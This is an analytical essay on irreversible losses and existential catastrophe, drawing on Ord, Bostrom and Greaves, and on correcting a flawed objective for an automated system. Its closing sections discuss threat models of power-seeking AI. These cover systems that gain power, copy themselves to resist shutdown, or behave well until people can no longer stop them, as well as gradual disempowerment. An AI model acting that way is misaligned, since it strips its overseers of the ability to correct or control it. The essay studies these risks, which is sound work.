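Suppose a town has a system manage its woods, with an objective that counts timber sales, tree cover and birds. The system fells a 600-year-old wood, sells the timber and replants the site. The residents are upset, and the town revises the objective. After a long wait, the new wood matches the old one in every measurable way.

Whether the loss of the old wood can be reversed depends on what a person valued in it. A resident who cared only about shade, timber and birdsong has now recovered everything except the years in between. Her neighbour valued the old wood because it had stood there since before the town existed, so his loss is irreversible. A revised objective can protect the town's other old woods for him and make the new one a pleasant place to walk, but it cannot give him back the wood he lost.

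The town in effect built Elliot's restoration thesis into the system's original objective, because any objective that scores only the present state of the world gives an original and a perfect copy the same score. A system that follows such an objective will treat felling and replacing the wood as no worse than leaving it alone, apart from the cost and delay, and will prefer to fell it whenever the value of the timber outweighs them.

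The town could avoid this by also scoring how the present state came about, for instance with a large penalty for felling any wood over 200 years old. But this works only if somebody adds the penalty before the wood is felled, because afterwards the penalty applies whatever the system does.

If the system could judge its results only by their resemblance to the old wood, telling it to bring the wood back would be worse than doing nothing. It might damage new trees to make them look ancient, which would raise its score without giving the neighbour anything he valued. He would do better to ask for a new wood that isn't made to look old, and a record of what had stood there.

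## Ord's unrecoverable outcomes and ordinary irreversibility

Ord asks how much of humanity's future a loss closes off, which is a different question from whether the loss can be reversed. The resident who loved the 600-year-old wood can never have it back, but he, his neighbours and later generations can still live well without it. Ord is concerned with losses that would take away that chance to live well.

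### What Ord means by an existential catastrophe

Early in *The precipice*, Ord warns that humanity has become powerful enough to make "mistakes from which we could never recover". He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens to destroy that potential.

Ord includes in humanity's potential futures that depend on inventions nobody has made yet. If a cure for ageing is possible, it is already part of that potential. He holds that people's choices can close off futures but cannot open new ones, so any fall in potential is permanent. He compares humanity to a child with many good lives ahead of her. An accident, a trauma or a poor education could close off those lives, and adults have reason to guard against this long before she chooses which one to lead.

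Ord and Greaves both use "humanity" broadly. Ord includes any moral agents that people may one day create, and Greaves uses the word as shorthand for Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Neither would call it a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species with equally good lives.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in. The first kind is human extinction. In an unrecoverable collapse, humans survive but permanently lose civilisation, as when a disaster damages the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". His example, which resembles George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is a totalitarian state that controls the whole world, so there is no foreign power to defeat it. The state uses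 indoctrination, surveillance and force so effectively that the few dissidents cannot even find each other.

Some of these outcomes would not look like disasters. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several of Ord's examples, including a world that gives up technological progress for ever and worlds that never recognise some serious injustice. People in these worlds need not lose anything they already had. In ordinary life, we measure most losses against an earlier state, such as a standing wood or a full bank account, but Ord compares the future people get with the futures they could have had. Restoring today's world exactly, and then keeping it that way for ever, could therefore be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

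An existential catastrophe occurs when recovery becomes impossible, which may be long before the worst suffering. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Similarly, if people today made a climate disaster in 2400 unavoidable, Ord would date the catastrophe to this century.

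### Permanent and drastic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. His *Existential Risks* (2002) classified risks by scope, as personal, local or global, and by intensity, as endurable or terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal, and would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later reworded the second outcome as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

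A loss must be both permanent and drastic to be existential. A drastic loss that lasts several centuries but is not permanent does not qualify, nor does a permanent loss that is not drastic. Bostrom counted a risk as endurable if people could recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it, and he put threats to biodiversity in this class. An endurable loss can therefore be strictly irreversible, because an extinct species may never come back even though humanity copes without it.

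Writers on existential risk do not always distinguish unrecoverable outcomes from ordinary irreversibility. Bostrom (2009) used "irreversibly" to describe what an existential disaster does. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, says that a collapse of civilisation is existential only if it is global and "irreversible". In such passages, "irreversible" means that humanity never regains its prospects, not merely that something is permanently lost, as happens in every war.

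In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also argued that people cannot manage existential risks with a reactive, trial-and-error approach, in which they see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. This approach is close to the correct-after-noticing strategy. He wanted people to anticipate new threats instead and to pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

Ord made the same argument in an interview with Andy Fitch. After an ordinary disaster, investigators can work out what failed, and voters who have seen the results will support change. After an existential catastrophe, there is no later chance to apply the lesson. Ord also admitted that institutions which must never fail even once may overreach and reduce humanity's potential in another way without anyone recognising it.

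Bostrom's claim is hard to dispute for extinction. It needs some care for the other two types, because the subjects of a permanent dictatorship might understand what had gone wrong but lack the power to correct it. The claim also does not rule out learning from smaller failures, such as a laboratory leak that infects ten people.

An essay published by IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, replies that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves and are strong enough to recover from their errors of design or judgement. If that were true, Bostrom's warning would not apply to anything people are likely to do. But this is a prediction about the size of future errors, and the history of smaller errors supports it only weakly.

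### A one per cent chance of escape

The word "permanent" is hard to apply when recovery is very unlikely but possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems right to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since people have almost the same reasons to prevent it as they would if escape were impossible. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was not permanent.

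Greaves gives a similar case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which the chance of overthrowing the regime is around 1 per cent. Ord's answer, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is that an existential catastrophe can leave "some remote chance of recovery". He leaves the threshold vague but says that very little of humanity's potential may remain. This is a sensible practical rule, but it requires a way to measure potential, and Ord deliberately does not define how the set of open futures determines that potential.

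Greaves examines three ways to define it. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, and humanity was heading for the flourishing future when the dictatorship took over.

If potential means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship destroys none of it, because people might still escape and reach the future worth 100. Greaves rejects this reading for that reason, and also because quantum fluctuations arguably leave nothing strictly impossible.

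Potential could instead mean the value to expect if humanity follows the best course of action available. Greaves rejects this definition too, since many of the feared outcomes are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to behave well in them. For example, if the dictators count as part of humanity, the best course of action would include their resigning tomorrow, so potential would still be close to 100.

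The remaining reading of "potential" is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of a future worth 100 has an expected value of 1, so on this reading the takeover destroys 99 per cent of humanity's potential. Greaves thinks this reading is right, and concludes that the definition would be clearer if it dropped "potential" and referred to expected value directly.

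In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves specifies that this means the expected value of humanity's future, and she measures the loss against the loss from immediate, painless human extinction. She suggests 90 per cent as a large fraction but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

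Using extinction as the benchmark assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views deny. People may need another benchmark if they think that only the interests of people who will exist anyway matter, or that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Some views give no weight to whether future people come to exist. Ord replies that all but the least plausible of these still support protecting future people from an unrecoverable collapse.

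The expected-value reading also removes the distinction between losing potential and failing to use it, which some people will want to keep. Suppose humanity loses its ambition and settles into a mediocre way of life, which people could abandon any day but have a 95 per cent chance of never abandoning. Expected value falls sharply, though every better future is still open. Ord says that humanity could waste its future without any catastrophe, and Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes losing potential from keeping it but never using it well. The distinction hardly matters for deciding what to prevent, because the same good futures fail to happen either way. But without it, Greaves's version departs somewhat from Ord's comparison with a child, in which adults protect her opportunities whether or not she will take them.

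On the expected-value definition, people can recover from an existential catastrophe. If the resistance overthrows the dictatorship against the odds, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was another eucatastrophe. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining expected value, even though only 1 is lost, compared with 99 at the takeover.

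"Unrecoverable" therefore describes the odds of recovery at the time of the loss. Another definition, which Greaves considers reasonable, depends on what actually happens: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of most of the future's value. Under that definition, nobody could be certain at the time of the takeover whether it was a catastrophe, but they could say it was 99 per cent likely to be one.

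That definition has the odd consequence that an act of kindness can count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it would count as one if a descendant of one of those children founded a permanent dictatorship.

### Calculating the expected loss

Most real cases involve some chance of recovery and some doubt about how good the recovery would be. Let *p* be the probability that humanity recovers, and let *q* be the value of the recovered future as a fraction of the original. If a future without recovery is worth nothing, the expected remaining value is *pq* and the expected loss is 1 − *pq*.

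| Case | *p* | *q* | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of full recovery | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
| Collapse with a moderate chance of a good recovery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 46% |
| Collapse with a high chance of a good recovery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Certain recovery to a very poor future | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

The dictatorship is existential by either of Greaves's thresholds, but a collapse with an expected loss of 46 per cent falls just short of the lower one. Under Ord's definition, such a collapse could instead be described as having a 40 per cent chance of turning out to be unrecoverable and therefore existential. Both descriptions support the same decisions. Making this collapse two percentage points less likely would be worth almost as much as making extinction one point less likely, because 2 × 0.46 is 0.92.

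Whether degraded restoration is existential depends on how much value is permanently lost. In the last row of the table, people are sure to recover, but the outcome is still existential because their future has only a twentieth of the value, perhaps with people never getting beyond small farming villages. A permanent shortfall of a tenth would not be existential. Convergence Analysis would call it a "non-existential trajectory change", but adds that non-existential doesn't mean unimportant. A tenth of everything humanity might ever achieve could easily exceed all the losses in recorded history.

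The formula leaves out some possibilities, such as an unrecovered state that is worse than nothing because most people in it would be better off not existing. Suppose a permanent dictatorship has a value of −0.5 on the scale where the original future is worth 1. With a 1 per cent chance of full recovery, the expected value is 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about −0.49. The expected loss is about 149 per cent, which is considerably worse than extinction.

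Calculating losses one event at a time can also hide a large total. If five successive wars each destroyed 40 per cent of the expected value that remained, only about 8 per cent of the original would be left, although no single war had destroyed half of it. A government that checked each war separately against the threshold would never find a catastrophe. Ord recognises that a series of smaller blows could lead to a terrible outcome, but he uses "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event.

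### A lock-in that nobody has discovered

An event can destroy nearly all of humanity's expected value without most people realising it. In Greaves's case "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and makes most people's lives grim. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else might reasonably keep hoping to overthrow it until the end of human history.

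Intuitively, the takeover is the catastrophe, but some definitions imply otherwise. If a catastrophe were a drop in people's expectations, the takeover would not count, because people stay hopeful. Extinction would not count either, because nobody would be left to revise them.

Suppose the public thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. If a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is 80. Then somebody leaks proof that the regime is permanent, and people lower their estimate to zero. A definition based on how far an event would lower expectations would count the leak as an existential catastrophe, even though the leak only revealed harm that the takeover had already done.

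Greaves's preferred definition avoids this result by adjusting probabilities for what an event would cause, which philosophers call "imaging", instead of what it would indicate, which they call "conditioning". A leak would not make the regime any more permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20 per cent and the expected value at 80. A permanent takeover does cause an enormous loss, whether or not anyone knows that it is permanent.

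She bases her probabilities on the evidence available to whoever is judging. For a catastrophe that people already know about, this has to be the evidence from before it happened. Otherwise, in 2023, someone who has known since 2010 that a dictatorship is permanent would judge that the takeover left no expected value to lose.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which suit the case of a secret lock-in, where the real chance of freedom falls at the takeover even if nobody notices. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1, and no event could change that probability. Greaves answers that there are also chances at a less detailed level, just as a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if physics determines its exact motion. However, it is unclear which level of detail to use for the future of humanity, so she leans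 towards probabilities based on evidence.

### Where the two notions come apart

If the last snail of a species dies and nobody has kept any of its cells, the loss is strictly irreversible, but humanity's future is hardly different. Even for someone who values snails for their own sake, the loss of one species, though real, is a tiny fraction of the value of everything that could still happen. The same is true of the galaxies that pass beyond humanity's reach every year.

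A permanent dictatorship is the opposite case. No law of nature keeps it in place, and the guards could open the prisons tomorrow at very little cost. So it is reversible on the strict view and cheap to reverse on the economic view. But only people who want to keep the regime have the power to end it. In Pols and Romijn's terms, it is irreversible for the subjects and reversible for the rulers. Whether an outcome is unrecoverable therefore depends on what people are likely to do as well as on what is physically possible.

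Ord counts a collapse that people repair after a thousand years as a setback. He says the generations who lived through it would find it terrible, but that over thousands of years it might look like one more dark age. Such a collapse would still involve billions of irreversible deaths.

Human extinction is an existential catastrophe and, on any ordinary understanding, strictly irreversible. So existential catastrophes and irreversible losses overlap, but neither category contains the other. A policymaker who knows that a loss is irreversible still has to ask how much of humanity's future it would destroy.

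Whether a loss is unrecoverable also depends on whose future is at stake. Bostrom gives permanent enslavement as an example of a local terminal outcome, and a life sentence as a personal one. Ord accepts that a country or culture could lose its longterm potential, but he reserves "existential" for humanity as a whole. An error that bankrupts a small company is unrecoverable for that company in the same sense, even though it has little effect on the rest of the world.

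### Would humanity recover from a collapse?

The calculation requires a value for *p*, for which there is no direct evidence. Ord uses "collapse" to mean an at least temporary worldwide loss of civilisation, in which people return to a pre-agricultural life without cities, writing or laws. Nothing like this has ever happened, even on a single continent. The Black Death killed between 20 and 50 per cent of Europeans, yet European civilisation survived intact. Ord infers that a collapse would probably require a death rate above 50 per cent in every part of the world.

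The Americas are a more worrying precedent. More than 90 per cent of the population may have died in the century after Europeans arrived, though the real figure could be much lower, according to *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020). The effects of disease are also hard to separate from those of war and occupation. Many peoples survived but the Aztec and Inca states did not, so this is better evidence that humans can survive enormous losses than that their institutions can.

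Ord thinks people would probably rebuild even after a collapse of civilisation. People have founded civilisations independently at least seven times. Survivors would start with domesticated animals, crops, tools and written knowledge, and would know that civilisation was possible. They could reuse the iron in old railway tracks instead of smelting it from ore, and getting coal from abandoned stockpiles and mines would take less work than mining it did in the 18th century.

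There would also need to be enough survivors to avoid dying out. Estimates of the smallest viable population range from hundreds to tens of thousands, depending on where people live, what technology they have and what they face. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million.

In a 2020 analysis on the EA Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered whether a collapse would lead to extinction within a few decades. In her most extreme scenario, 99.99 per cent of people die, leaving about 800,000. She concluded that extinction was very unlikely to follow directly. The number of survivors is well above the estimates of a viable population, but enough of them would need to be able to reach each other, because 8,000 isolated groups of 100 people would be much more fragile than one group of 800,000. Humanity could also survive without recovering, since humans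 lived as foragers for most of their history without being in danger of dying out.

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably regain its technology even after losing 99 per cent of its population, citing Hiroshima's rapid recovery after the atomic bomb. The comparison has a weakness, since Hiroshima could get food, materials and new residents from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse nobody would be able to send help. MacAskill was also more worried than Ord about fossil fuels. If people burn most of the easily reached coal, a later society may find it much harder to industrialise again, so he saw leaving some in the ground as insurance.

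More pessimistic writers doubt that past recoveries are a good guide. Luke Kemp, who studies the history of collapse, argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. Most subjects of ancient states were farmers who could keep feeding themselves after the state fell, while people today depend on global supply chains and live under the threat of nuclear weapons.

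Recovery might also depend on climate. The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible in the harsh and unstable climate of the last ice age. If they are right, the seven independent civilisations show that people can build civilisations in a favourable climate, and a catastrophe that ruined the climate could prevent another from arising for a very long time.

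There is even less evidence about *q*, the quality of what people would rebuild. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that a global catastrophe should lower the expected value of the far future even if humanity survives it. MacAskill gives one reason to agree, although he was writing about history, not collapse. He argued that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a rebuilt civilisation might regain electricity without abolishing slavery.

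At a *q* of 0.9, a collapse passes Greaves's 50 per cent threshold only if the chance of recovery is below about 56 per cent, and her 90 per cent threshold only if it is below about 11 per cent. Ord and MacAskill would put the chance well above these figures for most collapses. The historical evidence supports them on survival but is much weaker on recovery, because in every known case some functioning societies remained elsewhere. An unrecoverable collapse is easiest to imagine when the disaster that causes it also does lasting damage to the environment, as in Ord's example.

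### Suffering on a vast scale that ends

Under these definitions, a war that killed 7.9 billion of the world's 8 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation. Many people find this hard to accept, and Bostrom made it harder by describing the two world wars, AIDS and the great epidemics of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser category.

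Ord defends the distinction with a thought experiment from Parfit. One nuclear war kills 99 per cent of people, and the survivors' descendants rebuild after a dark age lasting centuries. Another kills everyone. If only the immediate deaths counted, the second war would be about 1 per cent worse than the first. Ord believes it is far worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards. Someone can agree with him and still consider the first war worse than anything that had happened before it.

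Bostrom also said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. He wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible" and terminal for many of its victims. Ord adds that people don't need a theory about the far future to see why they should prevent billions of deaths. These are good answers to the complaint about the definition.

They work less well as a defence of "mere ripples". Bostrom went on to say that the disasters he listed had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That is a claim about how much those disasters matter, and it depends on comparing them with a vast and uncertain future. If governments and charities then fund existential risks first, the category works as a ranking, whether or not it was meant as one.

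Greaves's hypothetical case "Short-lived astronomical suffering" shows that the ranking can be wrong. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives are nothing but torture, more than anyone expects to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, this reduces expected value by as much as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

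Greaves suggests excluding such cases by requiring the loss to be permanent, as her own preferred definition does. She argues that the outcomes people actually fear lower the value of the whole future, and that a definition that picks out these outcomes helps people focus on them. The requirement has to refer to how long the loss is likely to last, because otherwise a lucky escape from the 1 per cent dictatorship would mean the takeover had never been a catastrophe.

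The definition excludes the sadist's victims, but their suffering is, by stipulation, as bad as extinction. On expected value, a government that could prevent only one of the two would therefore have no reason to favour preventing extinction just because extinction is permanent.

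## Which kinds of loss defeat correction after noticing

A principal who plans to correct an objective after seeing the results usually worries about something narrower than the future of humanity. The owners of the recommender, for example, might worry about how much revising the objective would still help if they found out in two years that the community had deteriorated.

The model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built around the recommender shows what revision can achieve when every loss is reversible, and a small extension shows what changes when one loss is irreversible.

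### What a fixed objective does

The recommender example is one case of the model, which allows any number of attributes and other resource constraints. The principal's utility rises with every score, and in the example it is the sum of the four scores. Each score has a minimum. The principal can change the world only through the system, and knows nothing about its behaviour except that it will raise the proxy.

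If the scores ever settle, every attribute the principal left out will be at its minimum. If well-being were still above its minimum, the scores would not have settled, because the system could lower well-being slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue.

How bad this is depends on how low the floor is. With a floor of zero, the recommender's total falls from a peak of 20 to about 14.1 and no further. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 2 that pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Compact here means that the states do not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This tends to happen when returns diminish, so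 that a trade-off worth making at first stops being worth it.

Suppose there are two attributes, *x* and *y*, both starting at 0. Utility is *x* + *y*, the constraint is e^*x* + e^*y* ≤ 2, and the proxy includes only *x*. Lowering *y* always allows a little more *x*, so the system keeps lowering *y*, even though *x* can never exceed about 0.69. If *y* can fall no lower than −10, utility ends at about −9.3. If the limit is −1,000, utility ends at about −999.3, with the same gain of less than 0.7 in *x*.

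### What regular revision adds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the principal step in at regular intervals. Each time, the principal looks at the state of the world, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off.

If the principal has to prepare for the worst possible system, the best policy is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Such a system could destroy an enormous amount of well-being between two checks for a tiny gain in revenue. Checking more often doesn't help, because there is no limit to how much well-being the system could destroy for a given gain.

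Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and then assume that the system is efficient. An efficient system may still lower an omitted attribute, but only to free resources for a named one. The principal can then choose the proxy using each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility rises per unit of the constraint the attribute uses up.

In the recommender example, a score of *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), so low scores are the best to raise. Revenue and engagement start at 2, with a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being start at about 6.8, with a sensitivity of about 0.07. Lowering well-being by 0.1 loosens the constraint enough to raise revenue by about 0.3.

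By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases utility, as long as the world stays close to its present state. By Proposition 4, the principal can guarantee steady improvement by choosing the proxy this way at every check, provided the system moves too slowly to leave that neighbourhood between checks. The owners would start with revenue and engagement. By the time those had reached 6, the other two attributes would have fallen to about 3.7 and become the more sensitive pair, so the owners should have changed the proxy before then. With frequent checks, all four attributes would end up close to 5, where utility is at its maximum of 20.

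This guarantee depends on catching losses while they are small. Utility never falls between checks, so the owners never have a large loss to repair. But they have to see the whole state of the world at every check, including the community's well-being, which is hard to measure. If they learn about the community's well-being two years late, the guarantee no longer holds, because they have already gone past the best point and have to find a way back.

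The paper also considers a system that leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain and nobody has to notice a loss. In the recommender example, this system would achieve nothing, because revenue and engagement are already as high as they can go while the other two attributes stay fixed.

Combining both ideas works better. If the owners name revenue and well-being and hold the other two attributes fixed, the system brings revenue and well-being to 5. If they then name engagement and diversity, it does the same for those, and utility reaches 20 in two steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges on the best state if the owners name the most and least sensitive attributes each time, but they warn that each of its assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. Here the owners would also have to measure well-being.

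### Why the model always has a way back

Owners who have overshot can always recover in this model. Whether a state is possible depends only on its scores, not on what happened earlier, so any state that was once possible still is. The system can always return to it by first lowering each score that is too high and then raising each score that is too low, because lowering a score never breaks the constraint.

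In the model, change can go in any direction, and changing course carries no penalty. If the owners find diversity and well-being at zero, they can name those two attributes and the system will restore them. Every loss in the model is reversible, so its encouraging results about revision do not automatically apply to irreversible losses.

### Four outcomes for one attribute

The following calculations extend the recommender example and are not in the paper. The rules stay the same, but all four scores start at 5, so utility starts at its maximum of 20 a year.

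The owners again name only revenue and engagement. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the damage is immediate, so that those two scores go to 7.07, diversity and well-being go to 0, and utility drops to 14.14. Every year before the owners notice costs 5.86. When they do notice, they add the missing attributes, the system divides the available resources as well as it can, and diversity recovers at once. Well-being might do any of the following:

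- It recovers fully at once, and utility returns to 20.
- It stays at 0 for ever. The other three scores rise to 5.77 each, and utility is 17.32.
- It returns only to 3. The others rise to 5.51 each, and utility is 19.52.
- It grows back steadily from 0 to 5 over 100 years. The yearly shortfall starts at 2.68 and shrinks to nothing, and adds up to about 93.

The table gives the total loss from the date of the revision. It includes a row for owners who never revise the objective. The last column uses the discounting method that governments apply to public projects.

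| Well-being after the revision | Final yearly utility | Loss over 50 years | Loss over 1,000 years | Loss for ever, discounted at 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovers at once | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns only to 3 | 19.52 | 24 | 477 | 16 |
| Grows back over 100 years | 20 | 81 | 93 | 50 |
| Stays at 0 | 17.32 | 134 | 2,679 | 89 |
| No revision | 14.14 | 293 | 5,858 | 195 |

Staying at 0 is always worse than growing back slowly, because both start from the same point and only one improves. But whether a slow recovery is better than a partial one depends on how far ahead the owners look. The slow recovery gives higher utility from year 60 onwards, when its well-being passes 3, but because of its large early loss, its total utility doesn't catch up until about year 195. The partial recovery loses about half as much utility as the slow one over a century, but five times as much over a thousand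 years.

The discount rate matters in the same way. If the owners count losses for ever, the slow and partial recoveries are equally bad at a rate of about 0.6 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the partial recovery is less than a third as bad as the slow one. At the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent, it is about five times as bad. The four degrees of resistance therefore have no fixed order of severity, and two people who agree on every fact about the community could rank these outcomes differently.

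The ranking also depends on how much well-being the partial recovery restores. The slow recovery would become the better outcome after about 740 years if the partial recovery returned well-being to 4, but after only about 40 years if it returned well-being to 1.

### Repair bills and delays

Now suppose well-being will stay at 0 unless the owners pay for a one-off repair, which would restore it fully but cost the equivalent of 100 units of utility. They would gain 2.68 units a year from the repair. Owners who don't discount the future could reasonably pay for it, since the gains would exceed the cost after about 37 years. Owners who discount at 3 per cent a year would refuse, because all the future gains together are worth only 89 units to them.

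A delay in noticing can matter more than the kind of loss. At 5.86 a year, sixteen years of unnoticed damage adds up to a slightly larger loss than the whole century of slow regrowth. Delay can also make a recoverable loss partly permanent. If each year of neglect drives away some members for good, and so lowers the community's highest recoverable well-being by 0.5, then noticing after two years leaves a permanent shortfall of 0.13 a year. The shortfall grows faster as neglect continues, reaching 0.48 a year after four years and 2.68 after ten.

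### When revising the objective still pays

Even if well-being never recovers, revising the objective raises utility from 14.14 to 17.32, because diversity comes back and the system stops pursuing revenue past the point where it is worth having. This recovers more than half of what the owners lost. A strictly irreversible loss makes revision worthless only if everything the owners left out of the objective is permanently lost. If diversity were also stuck at 0, the owners could do no better than split the resources between revenue and engagement, which the original proxy already does.

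When a loss is prohibitively costly to reverse, revising brings the same immediate gain, and repair may later become cheaper. When a loss is slowly reversible, revising eventually recovers all of it, though perhaps for different people. With the degraded restoration in the table, revising recovers about 92 per cent of the yearly loss. Revising late is therefore better than not revising in almost every case.

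That does not mean the owners were right to rely on correcting their mistakes. In this version they started at 20 and had nothing to gain. In the earlier version, they start at about 17.6. Compared with never running the system, they would be about 2 a year better off if well-being returned to 3. If it grew back over a century, they would be above their starting point after about five years of regrowth. If it stayed at 0, they would be worse off by 0.24 a year for ever. Of the four losses in this example, only the strictly irreversible one leaves them permanently worse off.

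All these figures rest on the assumption that more of one attribute can make up for less of another, which is not true of everything people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and he starved because no amount of gold could make up for having nothing to eat.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them can represent a good that nothing else can replace. If utility is four times the fourth root of the product of the four scores, it is again 20 when each score is 5. If well-being returns to 3, utility is 18.9. If well-being stays at 0, utility is 0 however high the other scores go, and no revision of the objective can raise it. A principal who plans to rely on later correction therefore has to ask whether each possible loss could be reversed and whether anything could make up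 for it.

### Losing the power to correct

The last row in the table, in which the owners never revise, is the worst even if revising would restore well-being immediately and without any sacrifice. The owners may never notice the loss, or they may notice it but be unable to do anything about it.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress, regularly revising a system's objective works only while the principal can still change it. This condition is separate from whether a given loss is reversible. If the principal loses control of the system, even a loss that would otherwise be easy to reverse becomes permanent, and so does any later loss the system causes.

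A small risk of losing control can therefore matter more than the damage people are watching. Suppose the owners take ten years to notice the loss, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they lose control of the system for good. The delay reduces their utility by 59. The chance of losing control during those ten years is about 9.6 per cent, and losing it would reduce their utility by about 5,800 over a thousand years, so the expected loss from this risk is about 555. That is more than the thousand-year loss from either the partial or the slow recovery.

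Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts the damage done by ordinary technology with the damage done by a system that resists correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to undermine the cleanup. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation might do both. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals conflict with people's would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back.

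How hard correction is then depends partly on what the system does. Carlsmith imagines one that has made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People could regain control this way, but they might refuse to do that much damage. Loss of control, like the losses it makes permanent, can therefore be reversible in principle even when reversing it would do too much damage to be acceptable.

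Carlsmith divides the danger into a chain of claims about the period up to 2070: people become able to build such systems and have strong incentives to do so; safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use; some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage; the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and the result is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. He describes these estimates as subjective and unstable, so they are better evidence of how seriously he took the danger than of how large it is.

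He allows that correction might succeed. People might contain a series of worsening incidents, and each could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents helped to turn several countries away from nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. These are examples of societies changing course, but nuclear reactors did not act to prevent the change.

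Carlsmith also says that correction might fail because AI capabilities advance too quickly for people to learn from early failures, careful developers fall behind careless ones, or some systems behave well until people can no longer stop them. He compares the problem to climate change, which scientists largely agreed on in the 1980s and governments have still not solved. People may notice a loss and still not correct it if those able to do so are unwilling to make the sacrifices required.

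Some people would deny that permanent disempowerment has to be a catastrophe, because humanity's loss of control would matter less if the systems that took over created a very good future. One argument for expecting such a future is that any sufficiently intelligent system will come to recognise and pursue what is right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right choice, but he objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what is at stake. A good future would also depend on luck if people could not correct it when it went wrong.

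### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose the power to correct without any system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems take over most of this work, people could keep their votes but lose much of their leverage over governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes.

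Each step might be easy to reverse on its own. A firm that replaces its accountants with software can hire accountants again, but it may not survive if its competitors keep the cheaper software. A country that limits AI while its rivals do not faces the same pressure. Both can notice the loss, know how to reverse it and still decide not to.

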